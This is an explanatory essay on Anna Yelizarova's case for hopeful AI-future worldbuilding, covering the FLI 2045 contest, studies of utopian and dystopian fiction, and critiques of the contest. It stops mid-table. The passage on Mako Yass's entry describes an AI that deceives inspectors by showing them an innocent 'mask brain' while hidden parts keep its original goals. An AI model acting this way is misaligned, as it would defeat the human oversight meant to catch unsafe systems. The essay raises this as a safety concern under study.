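# Anna Yelizarova's case for positive visions of AI futures

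## Existential hope and the argument Yelizarova makes

Anna Yelizarova is a researcher and project manager who works on how societies might prepare for advanced artificial intelligence. She argues that people should develop detailed, believable visions of a good future with AI, because these give others something to work towards and produce ideas worth trying now. She made most of this case in 2022, while running a contest for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI is a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting people and to reduce existential risk, the chance of an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The contest asked teams to describe a plausible and desirable 2045 in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as a human at every task, had existed for at least five years.

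Yelizarova took a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in communication at Stanford. According to Future of Life Institute's *Anna Yelizarova*, a short staff biography, she helped program and model virtual worlds for the university's Virtual Human Interaction Lab, which studied how people behaved in them. She also took classes in immersive storytelling, according to Foresight Institute's *Anna Yelizarova, Future of Life Institute*, a speaker's profile. Some years later, she asked other people to create worlds in writing.

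At FLI she also led the Windfall Trust, a plan for a fund that would belong to all of humanity. It builds on the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit by contract to share their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large, such as 1% of world output. The Trust would hold that money and pay it out, starting with the poorest, until everyone had an income floor. By late 2024 FLI was turning the project into a separate non-profit, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*. Adrian Brown, whom CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* introduces as founder and chief executive, now runs it, and Yelizarova is its founding researcher. With eighteen others, she also co-wrote *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), a paper on how to spread AI's benefits to countries that might otherwise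 miss out.

### What existential hope means

Much of the work on positive visions of the future goes under the name "existential hope". The term's exact definition comes from Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), not Yelizarova. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, they arrived at the concept while trying to define existential catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord begin with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They then imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth, watches everyone and leaves no chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills the last humans. The volcano caused the extinction, but the regime had already done most of the damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers this case because it also counts the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. But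 suppose the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. Its arrival is still plainly something to prevent, but if people do escape, the loss was never permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the worth of each possible future weighted by its probability.

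An existential eucatastrophe is the reverse of an existential catastrophe, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. (J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale.) Existential hope is the chance of such an event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is one in a hundred. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1, and an escape would be a eucatastrophe because it raises expected value from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give a real example, the origin of life, which may have made the planet's expected future far more valuable. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves also describes events as good as existential catastrophes are bad, and asks separately how useful the notion is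 in practice.

On this definition, existential hope is a probability, which can be high or low regardless of how hopeful people feel.

Later users used the term more loosely. In December 2018 Ariel Conn, the host of FLI's podcast, offered listeners "a message of existential hope", and explained in Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018) that the institute works on existential risks because it is confident of a far better future beyond them. In the same episode Max Tegmark, FLI's president, complained that people had concentrated on making technology powerful and had neglected "the steering and the destination". The topics included worldbuilding, the construction of a detailed and consistent fictional world, three years before the contest. One guest, Allison Duettmann, had created the website existentialhope.com. Duettmann was from the Foresight Institute, a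 non-profit founded in 1987 that supports new technologies it expects to be beneficial.

Foresight Institute named a programme after the phrase. According to its *Existential Hope Podcast*, the programme aims to collect positive and possible scenarios so that more people commit to a brighter future and can start to map the obstacles on the way. Foresight later ran its own 2045 worldbuilding challenge, whose winners appear in *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*. By this point, "existential hope" refers to a mood and an activity as well as a probability. The claim that imagining good outcomes makes them more likely links these meanings, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord never make that claim. When they mention people who are raising existential hope, they mean people trying to leave the world well prepared for whatever obstacles come.

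Yelizarova's documented connection to existential hope is through Foresight Institute's events. She and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, were guests on the Existential Hope podcast in April 2022, according to Foresight Institute's profile page *A. Aguirre*. That November she was on the programme of a Foresight gathering in a French château with a talk called "World-building Wonderful Worlds with AI", which Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend US EU 2022* (2022) announced and Foresight keeps a recording of. On 27 February 2023 she joined Ord, the economist Robin Hanson and two others for a fireside chat at Existential Hope Day in San Francisco. The event's announcement, *Existential Hope Day satellite to EAG Bay Area February 27*, said that people pay much attention to threats and little to "what to aim for instead". Duettmann and Erkers's *Existential Hope Day 2023* (2023)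 reports that the speakers in the chat stressed the importance of envisioning positive futures, but it does not separate their individual views.

### The argument in five premises

Yelizarova's own reasoning is on record in two places from 2022. The longer is a podcast interview that she and Aguirre gave in February, Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The other is a set of remarks to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum for its May article *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022). She does not number her points or offer them as a proof. Gathered from her answers, they come to this:

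1. Dystopia saturates popular culture, and this shapes how society sees the future. In the Future of Life Institute interview she says that it is everywhere in films and books and that "it does something to our worldview". Three months later, in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*, she was more tentative and only wondered what the effect might be.
2. People work towards a future they can picture as worth having. If society had "a better relationship with the future", she told the Future of Life Institute podcast, she thinks people would be motivated to work for it.
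3. A detailed hopeful future is harder to imagine than a dystopia, because its author needs answers to some of the most pressing problems of the time. Two examples in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* are how to get governments to cooperate on AGI when they might race each other, and how to build AGI whose goals match human ones.
4. Some of those answers can become real policy. If entrants propose new institutions, she says in the same article, these "can become actual policy efforts we can pursue in the real world".
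5. People disagree about what they want, so anyone who hopes to find out must ask a great many of them. In the Future of Life Institute interview she calls even agreeing on a desirable future "a huge, huge challenge", and invites scientists, policy researchers, artists and writers from outside FLI's usual circle.

The argument's conclusion is that creating positive visions of the future helps to steer AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes this point more directly than Yelizarova does. In *Worldbuilding competition*, it hopes that detailed roadmaps to a desirable future will inspire real initiatives "to steer the development of technology in a positive direction". Yelizarova similarly hopes that the competition entries will inform FLI's practical work and that storytellers will take them up.

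Yelizarova's case contains two arguments. The first, about motivation, is that gloomy fiction discourages people, while attractive pictures of the future encourage them and lead them to do more. This requires an audience. The second, about invention, is that writing a hopeful world forces its author to solve problems, and some of the solutions may be good. That could work with almost no audience, provided one official with some power reads the relevant passage. Either argument could fail while the other holds, and testing them takes different evidence.

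Yelizarova's argument about motivation is missing a step near the end. A fairly small number of companies and governments make most of the decisions about AI, and she does not explain how a more hopeful public would change what they do. Voters could plausibly press for better rules, or hopeful people could take jobs where they could help, but her argument does not include either possibility.

The argument about invention depends heavily on the word "detailed", because anyone can write that everything turned out fine. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Yelizarova defends the date 2045 by saying that most people now living could still be alive then, and that entrants have to keep much of the present world, whereas in a very distant future they could reimagine almost everything. Entrants who have to fill in every year up to 2045 must explain how humanity got through the 2030s, which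 a writer who sets a story in the year 3000 can leave out. Their explanation may still be bad. An entry can announce, for example, that the great powers signed a treaty in 2031 and never say why they signed.

One could also doubt that dystopias are so much easier to imagine, since a believable one has to explain how the existing protections failed. The best reply on Yelizarova's behalf is that one unsolved problem is enough to ruin a world, while a good world needs a tolerable answer to all of the big ones.

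Yelizarova's later essay *The Missing Institution* complicates the picture further. In it, she proposes a global dividend, meaning regular payments to people everywhere from a fund that holds part of the wealth AI creates. As she wanted contestants to do, she describes a possible future, says plainly that it isn't a forecast, and designs an institution to fit it. But she starts from a future in which AI's gains go to a handful of companies and countries, which she concedes "may sound dystopian to many". Evidently, ideas for institutions can come from unpleasant scenarios as well as hopeful ones.

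Yelizarova's reading of history in the same essay is hard to reconcile with the claim about motivation. "The history of social policy is not a history of foresight," she writes. Societies built public schools, pensions and labour laws because industrialisation had made inaction too harmful, and 44 nations designed a new economic order at Bretton Woods in 1944 because depression and war had wrecked the old one. She thinks what matters is whether a draft is ready when the crisis comes. This is a more modest case for worldbuilding and probably a stronger one, since a vision could be useful even if it inspired nobody for twenty years, so long as someone could find it in an emergency. But if crises are what prompt societies to act, hope may not be what motivates people.

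### Aguirre's argument from goals

In the February interview, the host, Lucas Perry, asked why worldbuilding matters when humanity usually follows economic incentives to the next technology. Aguirre answered first, with an argument that differs from Yelizarova's but is easy to confuse with it.

In the Future of Life Institute (FLI) interview, Aguirre says that a person with long-term goals, such as a career or children, lives very differently from one who wakes each morning and goes through random motions. Aguirre says societies can have goals too, but lately they have tended to let technology and capitalism carry them along, and to think they can do little about it. Aguirre calls this "a very disempowered way to look at the world". The remedy is to describe a world two decades off that people would like, and then ask what would have to happen between now and then. (Planners call this backcasting,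 and FLI's later projects include a Foresight course that teaches it, according to FLI's *Envisioning positive futures with technology*.) Aguirre does not expect the chosen world to arrive, but claims that a society with a goal will probably get closer to it than a society without one.

Even if Hollywood had never made a dystopian film and everyone felt optimistic about the future, Aguirre could still argue that a society needs an aim in order to choose well. Yelizarova's first two premises are claims about psychology, which surveys and experiments could count against, whereas Aguirre's is mostly a claim about what it takes to act sensibly.

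The step from person to society is a weak point in the argument. A person who sets a goal also carries it out, but a society has no single will, and the people who would build a given future are often not the people who want it. It also isn't obvious that a society needs a positive goal, since "avoid catastrophe" is a goal too and gives plenty of direction. Aguirre partly answers this second objection with a comparison to parents, who rightly imagine everything that could hurt their children but would do the job badly if they imagined nothing else. Yelizarova's fifth premise helps more with the first objection than anything Aguirre says, because it starts from the fact that people disagree.

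### What Yelizarova excludes

Yelizarova aims to show futures that are "not dystopian". "We're not trying to push utopia," she says in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*, and she points out that the contest's worlds still contain conflict and struggle. Aguirre is more ambitious and, in the Future of Life Institute interview, enjoys the thought of a world that is good "unironically and unapologetically". Yelizarova's more modest aim is easier to defend against the charge of fantasy, but it makes her second premise somewhat harder to support, since people may not work hard for a future whose main attraction is that it is not terrible.

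She wants people to feel more positive about the future, though not "in the sense of, oh, everything will be fine". She hopes people can reach a future worth having if they work hard and deal with the problems.

Finally, Yelizarova does not endorse any one future. In the same interview, she said the Future of Life Institute was "not pushing for any particular future" and was mostly crowdsourcing suggestions. The institute repeated the disclaimer in a later podcast series about the imagined worlds, telling listeners not to take the ideas as its own positions. This neutrality follows from her fifth premise, and it protects the project from the suspicion that a small institute is choosing humanity's future. But steering needs a direction, and a large collection of attractive, incompatible worlds does not supply one until somebody chooses among them. That choice would have to be made in what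 Yelizarova calls the "bigger conversation" that the contest is part of.

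## Public imagination: whether dystopias discourage and hopeful pictures motivate

Yelizarova's argument about motivation depends on three claims: fiction about the future, especially about AI, is mostly dark; dark fiction makes people less willing to work for something better; and a picture of a good future makes them more willing. Researchers have run experiments on dark fiction and imagined utopias, but very few used stories about AI. Most of the evidence comes from novels about tyranny, people's descriptions of ideal societies, and charity appeals.

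### How dark the fiction is

Commentators on AI in fiction mostly assume that it is dystopian. In its list of projects, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls media depictions of the future "overwhelmingly dystopian" but gives no count. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research up to 2025, goes straight to explaining why dystopian narratives have become dominant. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, FLI's Emilia Javorsky complains about journalists as much as film-makers, recalling that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it.

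In an article for the politics site Good Authority, the political scientist Calvert Jones and her co-author Celia Paris describe searching a large news archive for "dystopia" and "dystopian". They found five mentions in 1985 and 25,078 in a single year about three decades later. Some of that growth probably comes from the archive adding more publications, and some from journalists applying the word to real politics. There is also hopeful fiction, such as FLI's own example, *Star Trek*. Yelizarova is probably right that dystopias are more common than hopeful visions, but "everywhere" is too strong.

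### What dark fiction does to people

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Jones and Paris ran three experiments, one with 272 adults recruited online and two with a total of about 700 college-age people. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, in which young heroes rebel against a cruel regime, and watched scenes from the film, while others saw nothing. Everyone then rated how justified various actions against an unjust government are, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

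Across the three experiments, people who had watched *The Hunger Games* rated armed rebellion 27 on average, compared with 20 for those who had watched nothing, and violent protest 27, compared with 21. Ratings of peaceful civil disobedience barely differed. On-screen violence does not seem to explain the change, since clips from the *Fast and Furious* films had no significant effect. The subject of protest does not seem to explain it either, since news footage of real protests in Thailand had little effect.

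In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris found no evidence for the "conventional wisdom" that dystopian stories reduce people's trust in politics and their sense that they can influence it. They also asked how likely people were to sign a petition, contact their representative, volunteer or comment on politics online. The average was 63 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 60 without it. Chance could easily produce that gap, and the margin of error allows for a true drop of at most two or three points. The average was lower after *Divergent*, at 52 against 58, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. In discussion groups, students told Jones and Paris that the genre made them angry and ready to act.

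This counts against the idea that dystopias make people give up. But Yelizarova is talking about a lifetime of dark films, and the comparison group had grown up with the same films, so the effect of one more dystopian story can't show what the earlier ones did. Jones and Paris did find that people who already knew *The Hunger Games* were about eight points more accepting of violent action (six after allowing for age and sex), but people who like rebellion may seek out such stories.

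The choice of story may matter too. In *The Hunger Games*, ordinary people can fight the tyrant. A film in which a machine outthinks everybody might leave viewers feeling that nothing can be done, which would fit Yelizarova's worry much better. The nearest evidence is about killer robots. Jones and Paris report in Good Authority that, according to the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, science fiction about them does not affect the general public's attitudes to autonomous weapons, although it does seem to influence heavy consumers of the genre. Survey experiments on AI have tended to use news articles about its benefits or risks, which are a poor substitute for a story.

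### Imagining a good future

The best evidence that picturing a good future motivates people comes from Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*. They asked Americans to describe their ideal society and then rate how much they wanted to take actions such as volunteering, giving money or talking to friends about the need for change. In an experiment with 201 people, those who had described a utopia averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale, against 4.34 for those who went straight to the questions. In another experiment, 197 people wrote about a utopia, an ordinary day or their present society. The result was similar, so the act of writing doesn't explain the difference.

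The exercise also made people less satisfied with their society. In the first experiment, the utopia writers averaged 2.61 for satisfaction with society, compared with 3.18 for the others, and were less inclined to think the present system fair. Hopeful pictures may motivate people partly by making the present look worse. That is compatible with Yelizarova's premise, though the effect is less cheerful than her description might suggest.

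Fernando and colleagues measured intentions minutes after the writing, and participants didn't have to act on them by giving time or money. They also calculate that each experiment had only a 56% chance of detecting effects as small as those they were studying, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

*The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of imagining good and bad climate futures among Americans who accepted that human activity contributes to climate change. Some participants imagined a future in which the world had dealt with climate change, picked three pictures to match and wrote about it for at least three minutes. Others did the same for a future in which the world had not. Everyone then rated their intentions to protest, donate, vote, sign petitions or cut their own energy use. The second experiment added a group who wrote about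 the state of the climate today.

| Task before the questions | First experiment (413 people) | Second experiment (about 440 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine a good future | 4.01 | 3.62 |
| Imagine a bad future | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| Think about the present | not included | 3.93 |
| No task | 3.63 | 3.35 |

*Average intention to act on climate change, from 1 to 7, in the experiments by Daysh and colleagues.*

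The good future did best in the first experiment. In the second, it had no significant overall effect, while the bad future raised intentions compared with no task. The second result deserves more weight because Daysh and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and used a better comparison group. But the bad future did no better than thinking about the present, so perhaps any serious thought about a problem helps.

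Their explanation is that a good future raises hope and lowers fear, and that both emotions push people to act. In the second experiment, fear correlated much more strongly with intentions to act than hope did (0.48 against 0.18), so a soothing picture could reduce motivation as much as it increased it. This explanation is less secure than the averages, because they measured emotions and intentions in the same sitting. But it fits Kashima and Fernando's (2020) argument, in *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, that a dystopia can also guide people, as a condition they strive to avoid.

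It is also difficult to apply these findings to the public, because the participants imagined their own futures, whereas someone who hears about a contest entry gets a stranger's. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this difference in *The As-If Machine*. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life under different policies, and compared using it with reading an expert's short story on the same subject. Co-writing moved attitudes further than reading did, by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding (1,007 people) and 0.54 for the cybersecurity of satellites (894 people).

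The experiment also included a group who co-wrote about something unrelated. Compared with that group, the personal stories had an advantage of 0.67 for satellites and 0.10 for science funding, though the second difference was not statistically significant. By subtraction, the expert's story did hardly better than the unrelated writing for satellites, and no better for science funding. Neither topic was a hopeful AI future, but if the pattern carries over, FLI's contest may have motivated its entrants more than the people who later read their entries.

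### When a pleasant picture saps effort

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has spent much of her career on the finding that people who daydream happily about success often try less hard for it. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) had 164 female students imagine themselves in beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined being admired by everyone, while the rest questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise as people prepare for effort, fell by about 1.7 points in the group that imagined being admired and hardly changed in the other.

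The effect in the shoe experiment was tiny. In another of their experiments, students who imagined the coming week going ideally felt less energetic than students who imagined it however they liked, and a week later they reported having accomplished less. Kappes and Oettingen think people enjoy the success in advance and relax as if they had already achieved it. People relaxed most when the daydream met a pressing need. Imagining a top exam mark lowered students' blood pressure more than imagining a glass of water did, unless the students were thirsty. This makes it harder to expect that picturing a more desirable future will inspire people to work more.

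The closest of these studies to a social cause is Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen (2013), *Positive fantasies dampen charitable giving when many resources are demanded*. They told 81 students about a shortage of pain medicine in Sierra Leone. Some vividly pictured the most positive side of its resolution, and others described the resolution factually. When asked for $25, 5% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed. When asked for $1, 75% and 55% agreed, a difference that could be chance. Only about twenty people in each group were asked for $25, so roughly one person agreed in the first group and six in the second. They also asked 133 other students to volunteer for the charity, and told about half of them that it had made little progress. Within that half, students who had pictured success offered an average of 0.06 hours a week, against 0.64 for the rest.

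These results may not contradict the utopia experiments. Ticking a high number on a scale of good intentions takes little effort, and Kappes and colleagues found no harm when the request was small. Hopeful pictures might make people readier to do easy things and less ready to do hard ones, though none of these studies tested this directly with utopias. If so, that would hurt Yelizarova's argument more than if hopeful pictures simply didn't motivate people, because the work she has in mind is hard.

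### Whether obstacles solve the problem

Yelizarova's insistence on hard work gives her a reply, because Kappes and Oettingen define a positive fantasy as one in which the path is smooth, with little thought of setbacks. Oettingen's own remedy, called mental contrasting, is close to Yelizarova's qualification. A person imagines the wish coming true, and then imagines the present obstacle to it.

However, mental contrasting does not encourage everyone. Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues (2005), in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, found that it makes people's commitment depend on whether they expect to succeed. People who think they can overcome the obstacle commit to the goal, while those who don't have good reason to drop it. This is useful for a student with an exam, but a member of the public thinking about AGI has little say in what happens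 and could easily give up. To motivate such a reader, a worldbuild would have to include something for that reader to do.

The contest's entries did contain obstacles. Yelizarova explained in the Future of Life Institute interview that each team had to supply two events and one data point for every year from 2022 to 2045, and answer questions about how their world had overcome its problems. Teams also wrote short stories about a day in 2045 and made a picture, video or piece of audio. The difficulties were most likely to appear in the timeline and the answers, while the stories and artwork could show only the finished world. People who see just the stories and artwork, which are the more entertaining half of an entry, may get something close to a pure fantasy.

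Even the timeline differs from mental contrasting, because it describes obstacles that invented people have already overcome. It may also be in the wrong order. In the second experiment by Fernando and colleagues, people who described their utopia first and their present society afterwards wanted to do more for change, but people who began with the present were no more motivated than the comparison groups. A chronological timeline begins with the present, whereas backcasting is closer to the order that helped because it begins with the future. Each condition had only about forty people, so the result is little more than a reason to try both orders on readers.

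### How the contest's worlds were to reach the public

Yelizarova hoped to put the finished worlds "in the hands of storytellers". She told the Future of Life Institute podcast that storytelling can be powerful in convincing people that some risks are real or that some futures are worth working for. FLI planned to publish the contest's twenty finalist worlds online and take public votes and comments for a month before the judges ranked them.

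The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then turned the winning entries into an eight-part podcast series, *Imagine A World*, interviewing the teams about their ideas and the difficulties they had. In its blurb, FLI places the contest "last year", which dates the series to 2023, although its list of projects gives 2024–2025. FLI also invites listeners to ask whether they would want to live in each world and, if not, what they would prefer. This is sensible, since listeners who do so are doing roughly what the participants in the utopia experiments did.

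The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also ran the BlueSky Screenwriting Competition, which it lists under Los Angeles and 20 October 2022. FLI asked for pilot scripts set in a positive future, with themes of racial equity, climate change, progress towards peace and beneficial uses of AI. A television series could reach far more people than an interview podcast, but FLI's short entry on the competition mentions no winner or production.

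FLI doesn't give audience figures in its descriptions of the podcast and the competition, or mention testing whether either changed anyone's attitudes. The podcast is on Spotify, Apple Podcasts and YouTube, so a play count from one host would leave out people who listened elsewhere, and even a complete count would not show what listeners thought or did afterwards. FLI could test the podcast's effect fairly cheaply by giving some people an episode and others an unrelated one, then asking both groups a month later to do something that takes real effort.

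Fiction can also influence policy without changing the public's mood. According to Jones and Paris in Good Authority, Daniel Furman and Paul Musgrave found evidence that Tom Clancy's thrillers shaped key aspects of foreign policymaking under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. A worldbuild might also reach policymakers, though the Clancy example doesn't support the case for hopeful fiction in particular.

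## Plausible scenarios as a source of policy ideas

An imagined world can help policymakers even if the public never reads about it, provided it contains a good idea. Yelizarova's third and fourth premises are that anyone who describes a hopeful future has to solve real problems, and that some of the solutions can become policy. The contest entries show how well their authors solved these problems, but it is harder to trace whether anyone then used the solutions.

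### What entrants had to explain

The Future of Life Institute fixed the outline of the world in advance, describing it in a launch post on an online forum. The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for five years. In this world, AI is changing one industry after another. The balance of power between the US, the EU and China is stable but uneasy, while India, Africa and South America are catching up fast. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.

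Each entry had four parts (timeline, answers, stories and artwork), and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) disqualified timelines that covered fewer than ten years. The first prize was $20,000. According to FLI, 144 teams from 44 countries entered, with 352 members in total, and 20 teams became finalists.

More than any other part of the entry, the questions made entrants explain how their worlds worked. Entrants had to describe how their world kept AGI safe and under control, how it avoided arms races and wars over AI, and how AI had changed who holds power in the US, the EU and China. They also had to say whether wealth was more equal than in 2022, and by how much. FLI wanted the four parts to be consistent, so an entrant who used a treaty to prevent an arms race also had to say what year it happened.

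But most answers had a limit of 250 words, and an author could name a mechanism without explaining it. The entrant David Wood, blogging as dw2 (2022), answered the safety question in *Timeline to 2045* by describing a global safety project built around principles from a book published in 2021. A reader can look those principles up and criticise them. In Harmonic AGI Team's *Team Harmonic AGI's Answers*, the catalyst is "Unity Logic", an invented algorithm that turns AI towards harmony, but the answer only names this solution and doesn't supply it.

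### The inspections in "To Light"

Mako Yass, who lives in Auckland and has a background in programming and analytic philosophy, won the contest with "To Light". By 2045 in this world, a pill prevents most diseases, everyone owns an equal share of humanity's future resources and some people live in vast structures around the sun. Humanity survives long enough to enjoy this because researchers learn to inspect AI systems before releasing them. Yass's *Appendix to a safe path* explains the inspections in more detail than the story does:

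1. Researchers learn to decode how an AI stores its knowledge. They look for the patterns that familiar facts would leave (the sky is blue, the sea is blue, the sky is above the sea) and use those they recognise to work out the rest.
2. They find the process by which the AI puts questions to itself, and insert questions of their own. The AI should answer honestly because it does not know that anyone else is asking.
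3. They ask what it expects to happen after its release. For example, if it had free access to the internet, would there still be things like humans walking around in an earth-like environment in 100 years?
4. If the answer is alarming, they take it to world leaders, who set up an alliance that every advanced AI laboratory in the world must join.

Yass reasons that leaders can dismiss an abstract argument about future danger, but not an AI's own prediction that releasing it would wipe out humanity.

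The technical steps assume that people can read an AI's knowledge, and Yass does not know how safe that assumption is. They also assume that the AI has not prepared for the inspection. Yass describes a system that builds an innocent "mask brain" for the inspectors to read, while a small hidden part keeps the original goals. Yass admits to having no way of preventing this, so a reassuring result would not prove that an AI is safe. Yass still thinks the inspections are worth having, because they only need to catch some dangerous systems some of the time to frighten governments into acting.

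The political steps are vaguer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast episode about "To Light", the host asked why developers would look for bad news about their own systems. Yass replied that none of them want to die, conceded that organisations don't always act accordingly, and suggested a great deal of public funding for safety work inside AI laboratories. A frightened government might also try to seize the dangerous system before its rivals did.

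Even so, Yass's experience supports Yelizarova's third premise. Yass told the Future of Life Institute that before the contest he could see no solution to the geopolitical problem, and that the challenge led him to think of one, though with no guarantee that it would work. He also said he entered mainly because other people were calling the brief impossible.

### Worlds on easy mode

A commenter on the Future of Life Institute's launch post, kokotajlod, was among those who doubted the brief. The commenter argued that whether the future goes well depends partly on things nobody controls, such as how hard it is to give AI the right goals and the speed of takeoff (AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it). Authors who must reach a good ending will assume favorable conditions. Anyone who then copies their policies will fail, because the real conditions may be much worse.

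The commenter compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. Those people would have written about a virus that spreads slowly and kills few people, with excellent masks and vaccines and a public that obeys every lockdown. A government that based its plans on those stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to damage the economy and people's mental health, but too mild to control the virus.

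An FLI organiser agreed, replying that the interesting cases are those in which things turn out well "due to agency rather than luck", and said the team would consider adjusting the rules to emphasise this. The commenter suggested telling entrants that they could propose actions as difficult as they liked but had to keep the background realistic. The commenter thought it more important that FLI warn anyone who planned to act on the entries.

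It can be hard to say what counts as luck, however. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner, one of the finalists, describes his entry as a world where governments adopt prediction markets (in which people bet on future events, so that the prices serve as forecasts) and other new ways of making decisions, and become wise enough to coordinate on AI safety. In the forum discussion, he admitted to "playing on easy mode", because the story made the spread of these institutions sound "effortless and inevitable". He hoped that it would inspire people to put in the effort. Adopting an institution is a human choice, but a small group of reformers has almost as little control over the choices of dozens of parliaments as over the speed of takeoff.

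"To Light" is realistic, even pessimistic, about the technology, since Yass assumes that dangerous AI is the default and will probably arrive abruptly. The politics are easier, as delegates to the global alliance need only a week of relaxed discussion to agree on how to combine everybody's wishes. Yass says in *Appendix to a safe path* that he finds this line very funny. He did not want to predict endless conflict in case doing so helped cause it.

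The objection is therefore strong against adopting a whole world as a plan but weaker against borrowing one idea from it, because the borrower can test the idea under worse assumptions. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, provides a method for this. It combines six major uncertainties into five futures and leaves out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test a policy in each. Inspections like Yass's might work well in a future with a few large AI developers but badly in one where anyone can build a powerful system at home.

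### Five quiet years after AGI

Other commenters on the launch post thought the ground rules contradicted one another. Czynski, the most insistent, argued that an AGI able to improve itself would transform every industry at once, probably within months, and that no balance of power could survive it.

Another commenter, Rohin, replied that in a gradual takeoff, the world economy would double over eight years before it ever doubled in two. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9% a year. If growth reaches that rate halfway through the eight years, and people call the AI of that moment AGI, four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by the two-year doubling. At least six years would then pass before the world becomes unrecognisable, which leaves room for the five years in the rules. Czynski answered that growth on this scale would still upset geopolitics, which seems right. Rohin's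 calculation shows that the dates are possible, but doesn't explain how three rival powers stay level while the world economy grows so quickly.

Someone who helped write the rules defended them as deliberately conservative, because FLI wanted to vary one thing at a time, and promised that later exercises would try more radical assumptions. They also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated chance of takeoff lasting more than 60 months was then about 20%, so FLI knew it was asking for a fairly unlikely world.

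Forecasts from late 2026 make the rules look stranger still, because the rules require a slow aftermath to AGI rather than a late arrival. In *World Building Contest*, one entrant's planning notes, AGI arrives in late 2026. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. If it arrived in 2029, the great powers would have to keep their balance for 16 years, until 2045. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which would leave exactly the contest's five years before 2045.

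### Ideas that left the page

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had some reason to expect worldbuilding to produce real policies. Aguirre traces the idea of fiduciary AI assistants, which would have to act in their users' interests as a lawyer does for a client, to a worldbuilding meeting in 2019. FLI wrote in its launch post that several of its policy initiatives began at a 2019 worldbuilding event, the Augmented Intelligence Summit, but did not name the initiatives.

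There is less evidence that the 2022 contest influenced policy. In Yass's fictional timeline, the inspections come from the worldbuilding contest. But in its own account of the competition, the Future of Life Institute names no policy resulting from the contest, and still describes real-world initiatives as something it hopes to inspire. The only results it mentions are the podcast and other media work. Someone may have borrowed an idea without acknowledging it, but Yass's inspections, for one, would be almost impossible to trace, because he expects them to become part of existing research into what happens inside AI systems.

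The policy that Yelizarova went on to develop started from the Windfall Clause, which researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in 2020, so the contest does not explain her policy either.

### The global dividend

Yelizarova's essay *The Missing Institution* applies scenario thinking to a single policy. It is part of a series on the economics of AGI, which Cheng (2025) opened in April with *Forging A New AGI Social Contract*. Cheng listed Yelizarova as a contributor to the series, so the essay probably dates from 2025.

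In Yelizarova's scenario, AI does a growing share of work better and more cheaply than people, and the money that once paid wages goes to the owners of AI. Goods become cheaper, but many people's incomes fall faster than prices, so companies can produce more than their customers can afford. Governments that depend on income tax lose revenue just as more people need help. Poor countries may suffer most, because companies that moved production abroad for cheap labour could bring it home once machines cost less than that labour.

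This is close to what kokotajlod recommended three years earlier. Yelizarova keeps the background difficult, and the hope comes from how people could respond to it, by giving everyone a claim on a global fund.

She offers two precedents. Alaska pays each resident roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, but the state can cut or suspend the payments when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and children's shares stay in trust until they grow up. Both schemes show that a community can share a windfall for years, and the Cherokee one shows how legal protection can make the payments harder to cut. But in each case one government already controlled the money. Nobody has that control over the world economy, so Yelizarova has to look for other sources.

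| Possible source of money | Weakness |
|---|---|
| AI companies sign a contract to share extraordinary profits (the Windfall Clause) | They can hide, move or reinvest profits, and put off reaching the threshold |
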